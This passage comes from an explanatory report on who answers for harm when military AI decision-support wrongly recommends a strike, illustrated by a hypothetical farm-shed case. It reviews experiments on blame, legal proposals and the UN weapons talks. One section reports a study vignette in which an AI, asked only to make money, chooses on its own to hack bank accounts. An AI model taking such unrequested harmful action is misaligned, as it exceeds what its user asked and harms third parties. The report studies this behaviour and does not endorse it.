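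Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Sparrow's aircraft as an experiment

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack a metal factory. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others read that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions.

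Participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human pilot (d was between 0.58 and 0.73 in the three countries). They held the AI less responsible than the human, with a d of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average score was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany. The average for the general and the pilot together hardly changed with the type of pilot, so participants seem to have moved some of the pilot's responsibility up to the general. They didn't move all of it, because the general who sent the AI still scored lower than the human pilot.

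People partly judge responsibility as if it were a fixed amount to be divided, though philosophers such as Oimann deny that it is. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people on cases, some of them military, in which a human and a machine each act on their own. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and breaking one mattered equally for humans and machines. A commander could therefore receive less blame by showing that the software was badly made, even if that doesn't excuse a failure to send the drone.

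In 2019 Bertram Malle and colleagues used a harder military case, in which a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to choose between a missile strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. More than 80% of the participants who were willing to judge the machines thought the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding. Yet they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they pictured the human pilot as part of a chain of command.

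In all these cases the machine acts or decides for itself, whereas the launcher model only made a recommendation. Experiments on machine advice are closer to the farm shed case in that respect, but most of them come from medicine.

### Following the advice or overriding it

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

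*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023–24 | German adults | German doctors |
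|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. For either dose, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in the later American sample. The protection shrank by about two-thirds, and the two studies can't show why, although Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern held up over time. Among German adults the protection was smaller still, and almost nothing for the unusual dose.

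Doctors who overrode the AI to give an unusual dose got the lowest rating in every sample. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one were rated no higher than those who accepted it, except among German adults, where the difference was not statistically significant.

A radiology experiment shows that blame also depends on how a person comes to disagree with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, although an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also looked at it before seeing the AI's result.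 Earlier work by the same team, using the same case, found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also made them more lenient.

Advice from a person may protect the decision-maker as well as advice from an AI does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could punish people who had made selfish choices in a game with real money. They punished those who had followed selfish advice less than those who had received no advice, and the punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human. However, when somebody followed selfish advice, participants held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser (37.8 against 35.7).

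### What a commander would learn from this

One of the radiology researchers, Grayson Baird, says that doctors have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because if they do and are wrong, "this will be used against you". A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be for an officer who cared only about avoiding blame. Let F be the blame for following a wrong recommendation and O the blame for overriding a right one. The earlier formula for setting an alert threshold applies here too, with blame in place of harm. The officer should follow a recommendation whenever its chance of being right is above

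F / (F + O)

A rough measure of blame is the number of points by which a rating in the table falls below 7. For standard advice in 2020, F is 1.23 and O is 3.13, so the officer would follow any recommendation with more than a 28% chance of being right. With the later American figures, the threshold is 41%. But an army that thinks a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher would want at least a 90% chance of being right.

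These percentages only illustrate the direction of the incentive, because ratings are not punishments and an officer who doubts an alert can often wait, whereas a doctor has to choose some dose. Whether people blame the officer for waiting may depend on whether the launcher then fires. The incentive could also be stronger in war than in medicine, because the army notices at once when a launcher fires on its troops but may record a strike on a farm as a success.

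The army can change these incentives. If its orders require a drone flight before any strike on farmland, a commander who waits for one is following standard practice, although the medical results suggest this protects them less than one might expect. The radiology result is another reason to have operators say what they see before the model's label appears, because this might protect an operator who disagrees with the model and turns out to be wrong. Recording the model's error rate for the district would also help, because it would give a court a reason to accept that doubting an alert was sensible.

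*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on the first dosage experiment, points out that liability is likely to influence the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers who make them, as well as the doctors who use them. The experiment concerned only a doctor whose hospital already used the system, so it can't show whether the hospital was wise to buy it. Likewise, an experiment that concerned only a soldier using a military AI model couldn't show whether the army was wise to adopt it.

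There is less evidence from soldiers, and most of it is about how responsible they feel. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, military cadets who played drone operators rated themselves as less responsible when an AI supported them. Oimann and Salatino (2025) describe experiments by Emilie Caspar and colleagues in which one volunteer ordered another to give a third a painful shock. Both the volunteer who gave the order and the one who obeyed had a weaker sense of causing the result than when they acted alone. Yet those giving orders rated themselves as more responsible when they commanded a robot than a person. If operators feel less responsible but observers still blame them, they may be less careful than is in their own interest.

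### Do people blame the machine itself?

People blame AI systems, and not only when the systems act alone. A study by Louis Longin and colleagues, summarised in Drewlo's *Who's to Blame?*, found that people strongly regard AI assistants as tools but still give them a share of the responsibility along with their human user. This is odd, because people don't normally hold tools responsible. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may wrongly attribute bad intentions or recklessness to the machine. Or people may talk as if it had a mind because that is an easy way to make sense of what it does.

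Some of the blame people place on an AI may be meant for the people behind it. In one of the studies in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants explained their ratings, and those who mentioned the developer or the user blamed the AI less and the user slightly more than those who didn't. An inquiry that names the people who chose the training pictures might therefore reduce the blame placed on the AI.

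How a system is described can have the opposite effect. Joo found that seeing a humanlike mind in an AI led people to blame it more and the humans involved less. This is a problem for Scharf and Bazzy's term "digital subordinate", because the public may take it to mean that the AI was partly to blame. Oimann and Salatino see a similar danger, that superiors will hand tasks to machines because machines can serve as scapegoats. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2022 study that Kneer and Christen cite, found that superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person. The general in Kneer and Christen's own experiment fared worse with a machine, so the effect seems to depend on the case.

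### When nobody asked for the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on uninstructed harm. British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user scored 50 and the AI 74. These last scores barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, so blame depended much more on whether the user had asked for the harmful act than on how much further independence the AI had.

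The result only partly supports a commander who never asked for a strike on a farm. The commander approved a strike on that particular building, whereas the user in the story was never shown the hacking for approval. A score of 50 is still a lot of blame for someone who made an innocent request.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants blamed the user less, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed about the same. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, though the user's actions were the same. The versions went to separately recruited groups, so differences between the groups may explain part of the difference in blame. Still, a lawyer defending a commander would have good reason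 to describe every component of the targeting system in detail.

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had skipped the tests or had run them and ignored the results. The user's instructions also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Still, the result contrasts with criminal law and the government contractor defence, both of which can favour a supplier that never looked for a fault.

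People blame organisations too. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports experiments in which 780 people read about an AI that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, so that the patient dies. They rated the AI, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 of these people, the ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary, although lawyers and regulators treat this difference as important. Removing the nurse from the process altogether had a very large effect on the nurse's score (d above 1.39).

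The second experiment varied whether the system was under meaningful human control. To qualify, the system had to respond to what matters morally to the people in charge, and its behaviour had to be traceable to somebody who understood its limits. Meaningful control affected the scores of the IT staff and the board, but explained only about 2% and 3% of the variation in them, and it had no measurable effect on the nurse's score. For the farm shed, this suggests that proof of the army's poor testing would increase the blame on the army and the integrator without reducing the blame on the operator, who risks becoming a moral crumple zone.

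None of these experiments compares a learned error with a programmed one with everything else the same. Carro and Lagnado varied what the user asked for, and Kneer and Christen varied whether the pilot was human. Researchers could easily test the difference directly by telling half the participants that a programmer wrote a rule treating earth banks as a sign of launchers, and the other half that the model learned this from its training pictures. People might blame the integrator less for the learned pattern because nobody chose it, or just as much because somebody chose the pictures.

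### From public opinion to rules

Such surveys can predict how a jury, a parliament or a newspaper may react, but they can't show who deserves blame, because people might be wrong. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, a set of seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than the passengers of an ordinary taxi, although neither group was driving. The ratings alone can't show whether this reflects a sound idea about foreseeing the risks of a new technology or just a wish to find somebody to blame.

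Oimann and Salatino use General Yamashita's conviction to make the same point. The conviction is controversial because it is doubtful that he knew of his troops' crimes or could have stopped them. That objection applies whether or not he felt responsible or the public blamed him.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes real cases difficult. Participants are told for certain who did what, whereas an investigator has to establish it from logs and test reports. They don't hear witnesses or opposing lawyers. Most of them live in rich countries, and none had lost relatives in the strike they were judging. An American or German sample may show reasonably well how those countries would treat their own officers, but not what the farm workers' families would think fair.

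Even so, there is a case for keeping rules fairly close to what people think. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may see a rule as unfair, and be less willing to comply, if it seems to assign responsibility arbitrarily. John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want somebody punished but nobody deserves it. They might then punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law. Kneer and Christen's results fit the first half of Danaher's argument, because their participants wanted as much responsibility assigned when an AI had dropped the bomb as when a human had. Nobody has shown that such a gap reduces trust in the law.

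Oimann and Salatino add that studying people's reactions can reveal side effects of a rule before anyone adopts it, and that moral ideas about responsibility grew out of such reactions. They do not conclude that the public should decide. If people blame an operator who had 20 seconds to check a target, a court can still acquit them. But the court would have to explain who set the 20-second limit, or the public may conclude that nobody answered for the deaths.

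## Which rules would ensure that someone answers?

Under existing law, the families of the twelve farm workers might get neither money nor an explanation, and the army could keep using the model on farmland. After such a strike, people want compensation, punishment, prevention and an explanation. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have proposed new rules that would each help with some of these, but none would secure all four. States agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but they have not made that principle binding, and their weapons talks mostly leave out software that only recommends targets.

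### Making the state pay without proof of fault

In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when nobody intended the violation or acted carelessly. She called these violations "war torts", after tort law, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harming others. In 2022 she extended the proposal to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

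The idea has a precedent in space law. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

Crootof's first version would not clearly cover the farm shed strike, because a commander approved it. Under the second, the state would owe compensation once the families showed that its missile had killed their relatives, and they wouldn't need the training pictures or the testers' annex. This second version would also cover the case where the army strikes carefully and has probably broken no rule.

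The strongest objection is that a rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. Whether a state would do so depends on the amount. The United States paid about $6,000 per death after Kunduz. At that rate, a strike that killed twelve people would cost $72,000. If checking an alert took a $2,000 drone flight, that sum would cover 36 checks. An army that looked only at its budget would therefore check alerts only if skipping the check caused such a strike more than once in 36 alerts. At $1 million per death, it would check them if the rate were above one in 6,000. The rule can therefore prevent strikes as well as compensate for them, but only if somebody other than the army sets the amount.

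A rule limited to AI would also give armies a reason to prefer human analysts, even where the analysts make more mistakes. Crootof's 2022 version avoids this because it applies no matter how the army found the target. But the states with the most active armies would pay the most under it, and their consent matters most.

### A crime of careless deployment

Jens David Ohlin, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is more likely to be reckless than to intend a crime, and that international criminal law deals poorly with recklessness. One remedy is a separate, lesser offence of recklessly or negligently putting a system into service. Courts could then punish careless officers without treating them like people who massacre civilians.

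The American offence of reckless endangerment could serve as a template. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly putting others in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. A similar offence for military AI would avoid a problem of proof. Scharf and Bazzy point out that harm from decision-support systems often comes from several systems and people acting together, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct a system that has changed since the strike. If the crime is sending an untested model to a farming district, the prosecutor needs the deployment order and the test report, and doesn't have to explain why the model gave the shed a score of 0.94.

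The obvious defendant in the farm-shed case would be the head of the configuring unit, who moved the system without reading the annex. Failing to read it was negligent but probably not reckless, so if the offence required recklessness, the officer would again benefit from not having read it. Lawmakers could avoid this by making it an offence to field a system without checking where the army had tested it.

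Officers might respond by refusing software that would have saved civilians. It would also be hard to show that they disregarded a risk, because, as Scharf and Bazzy note, armies adopt these systems partly to reduce human error. An officer who follows one can therefore look careful. The law could reduce the first problem by giving a defence to anyone who obtained test results for the conditions of use and acted on them. This would also help with the second, because an officer who never asked for the results would have no such defence.

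A harder problem, which Bo has described, is the lack of political will to prosecute such cases. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter Act of 2007 lets courts convict organisations, including government departments, when gross management failures cause a death, but it exempts combat operations.

### Signing for the system in advance

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compared this to a blank cheque. The person would accept blame and punishment even with no other causal link to the harm.

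Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding version in 2022, called a "moral gambit". People who design or field an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted. They go ahead hoping it will work as intended, and accept that if it doesn't, the result reflects on their moral character. Taddeo and Blanchard think this can be justified only for weapons that are not meant to kill, so their proposal does not support an officer who wants to sign for a system that hunts launchers with people inside.

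Under the blank-cheque version, a named general would have signed before the army moved the launcher model, and would answer for the twelve deaths whether or not anybody had mentioned farmland. One objection is that consent can't create guilt. A court should refuse a volunteer who offers to serve a murderer's prison sentence, for example. Defenders can reply that the general is accepting the consequences of a risk that he or she authorised and was free to decline, rather than taking over someone else's guilt.

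That reply works only if the general knows the risk. Accepting responsibility for a stated risk would be fairer than accepting it for an unknown one. In the earlier example of a region with few launchers, the general would sign for about four wrong strikes in 85, with a drone check every time. An officer who has to sign for that number may well ask for a third check first. British policy already calls for a named person when the army redeploys a system, but it doesn't require this kind of figure.

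### Dividing the damages

A court can also assign each party a percentage of the fault and divide the damages accordingly. The best-known recent example involving automation comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a dropped phone.

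Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury did not clear the company that built the system just because a person could have intervened. The farm-shed families would want a court to treat the integrator the same way, but unlike in the Florida case, most of the fault probably lies with an army that has immunity. Suppose a court values the deaths at $24 million and puts 60% of the fault on the army, 30% on the integrator and 10% on the commander.

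| Rule | What the families receive | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share, and the army and commander are immune | $7.2 million | The integrator |
| The integrator owes the whole sum and cannot recover any of it from the army | $24 million | The integrator, including $16.8 million for other people's faults |
| The state pays the whole sum and then recovers the integrator's share | $24 million | The state pays $16.8 million and the integrator $7.2 million |

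Florida generally follows the first rule, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation. If the army were immune, that rule would leave the farm families with less than a third of the court's estimate of their losses. The last rule gives the best result, but it requires the state to give up its immunity or set up a fund.

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how to measure 30% of the responsibility for a strike, and a defendant could try to shrink its share by naming more parties. Courts accept these problems in ordinary accident cases, and a rough division is usually fairer than making whichever party is in court pay for everything. The percentages divide only the compensation, not the blame.

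### Records and access for investigators

The Tesla case nearly lacked some of its most important evidence. The car had sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers, but the company said for years that it couldn't find it, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. An operating log on a secret military network would be much harder for a family's lawyer to obtain.

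A record-keeping law would require the army to keep its operating logs and the developer to keep the training data and provenance records. Storage would not be a problem, since 60 alerts a day at two megabytes per picture take up about 44 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. The bigger change would be letting outsiders see the records. In the farm-shed case, an investigator with access could find the earth banks within days and warn every other unit that uses the model.

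Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Airliners carry flight recorders, and international rules require accident investigators to aim to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame, but those rules exclude military aircraft.

Armies will object that the records are secret for good reason. An enemy that learned the model looks for earth banks could build banks everywhere, or park its launchers away from them. Governments also want to protect their suppliers. At the UN talks in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the agreed text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

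Neither objection rules out using investigators with security clearance who publish only their findings. A harder problem is that people write less down if the record could convict them. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety inquiries separate from trials. For compensation claims, a law could also have courts presume against whoever should have kept a missing record, much as European rules presume a product is defective when a company withholds evidence. A criminal court could not make such a presumption, because the prosecution has to prove guilt.

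### Banning uses that nobody could answer for

If no rule can make someone answer for a use of AI, the remaining option is to forbid that use. The campaign Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over a weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects may be military targets only for a time, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers. An autonomous weapon that attacks such objects is more likely to hit one after it has become civilian again.

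This reasoning fits Minab, where part of a naval base had become a school, better than it fits the farm shed, whose use had never changed. A missile launcher is military by nature, so the ICRC's limit would allow an autonomous weapon to target launchers using the same model that mistook the shed for one. Neither restriction would have applied in these cases, because a person approved both strikes.

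An earlier rule in the UN drafts comes closer. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Nobody had measured how often the launcher model was wrong on farmland. A similar rule for decision-support software might ban any strike where the software's output is the only evidence that the target is military. The farm-shed commander would then have had to wait for the drone or call off the strike.

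Waiting is dangerous if the launcher is real, and some governments doubt that such bans protect anyone. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that accepts limits may also lose ground to one that doesn't. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) takes this risk seriously and argues that Western limits make strategic sense only if states can verify each other's commitments. A ban on strikes based on software alone would be easier to verify because a good operating log would show whether a second source existed, though states would have to let someone inspect the logs.

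Küsters and Conradie are more critical of the claim that rules must wait until the technology stabilizes. Researchers had described automation bias and opaque software years before armies used AI systems in Gaza and Iran.

### What each rule would deliver

| Rule | Compensation | Punishment | Prevention | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state pays without proof of fault | Yes, if victims have a court or fund to go to | No | Some, if the payments are large | No, because nobody has to show what went wrong |
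| Careless deployment becomes a crime | Usually not | Yes, if a prosecutor acts | Some | Partly, if there is a public trial |
| A named officer signs in advance | No | Possibly, though its fairness is in dispute | Considerable, if the officer sees the test results | A person to question, who may not know the answer |
| Courts divide damages by fault | Yes, but incomplete if the army is immune | Only through punitive damages, where the law allows them | Some, mainly by developers | Partly, through the evidence |
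| Armies keep records and admit investigators | No, but claims become easier to prove | No, but charges become easier to prove | Yes, because investigators can find a fault before it kills again | Yes, if they publish their findings |
| States ban the use | No | Only if breaking the ban is a crime | Yes, for the uses it covers | No |

Some of these rules interfere with each other. If a state pays compensation without contesting the claim, the families avoid a long trial but may lose their only chance to hear what happened. The threat of prosecution makes witnesses careful about what they tell an investigator. Other rules reinforce each other. The general can use records to see what he or she is signing for, and a state that pays for every wrong strike has a financial reason to read them.

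### What the UN weapons talks have produced

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This rules out blaming the launcher model for the farm shed, but it doesn't settle whether the integrator, the army or the commander is responsible. In a 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's expert group restated the existing law that a state is responsible for unlawful acts involving such weapons.

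The expert group's next drafts were more specific. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have required states to ensure "individual accountability" through a responsible chain of human command. It would also have required them to investigate possible violations of the law, but through "internal" mechanisms, so each army would have investigated itself. Other provisions called for steps against biased data sets and automation bias. By August 2026, the draft required the workings of these weapons to be traceable and explainable, which would have supported the case for keeping logs.

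Much of this was cut after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deletions, including the references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are the most important parts for a developer, since choosing training pictures is part of design. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair also cut back a paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". The report still contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but it is not a treaty, as France reminded the other delegations.

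Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so it normally excludes the launcher model. But the definition depends on what a combination of weapons and other components can do, not on how an army uses it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a literal reading could include parts of a network that merely might feed data to an autonomous weapon. If the army linked the launcher model to drones that could fire on their own, the whole network might count as an autonomous weapon, even if a commander approved every shot. Nobody knows whether the delegations intended the definition to be that broad.

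The treaty's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), but the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

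### Declarations that cover decision support

Outside the weapons talks, more than 50 countries have endorsed a broader declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee important military uses of AI, and for systems that have clearly defined uses and can be audited by staff. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries backed a "Blueprint for Action", which repeats that responsibility can never pass to machines. At the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

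| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | No | Not clearly |
| CCW expert group's report, September 2026 | No | Usually not |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | It commits states to two more years of talks | Only if the new text goes beyond the report's definition |
| American-led declaration (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026) | No | Yes |
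| Additional Protocol I and the rules on state responsibility | Yes, though the United States has not joined the protocol | Yes, because they apply to the attack however the army found the target |

The UN General Assembly can't bind states on this subject either, but its votes show where most of them stand. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons on 29 October 2026. Three weeks after that report, the conference failed to agree on negotiations.

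Løvold expects the states that want binding rules to seek them outside the CCW. Governments that could not get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW wrote their own treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that signed it, and it would cover the farm shed case only if they chose to include software that leaves the final decision to an officer.
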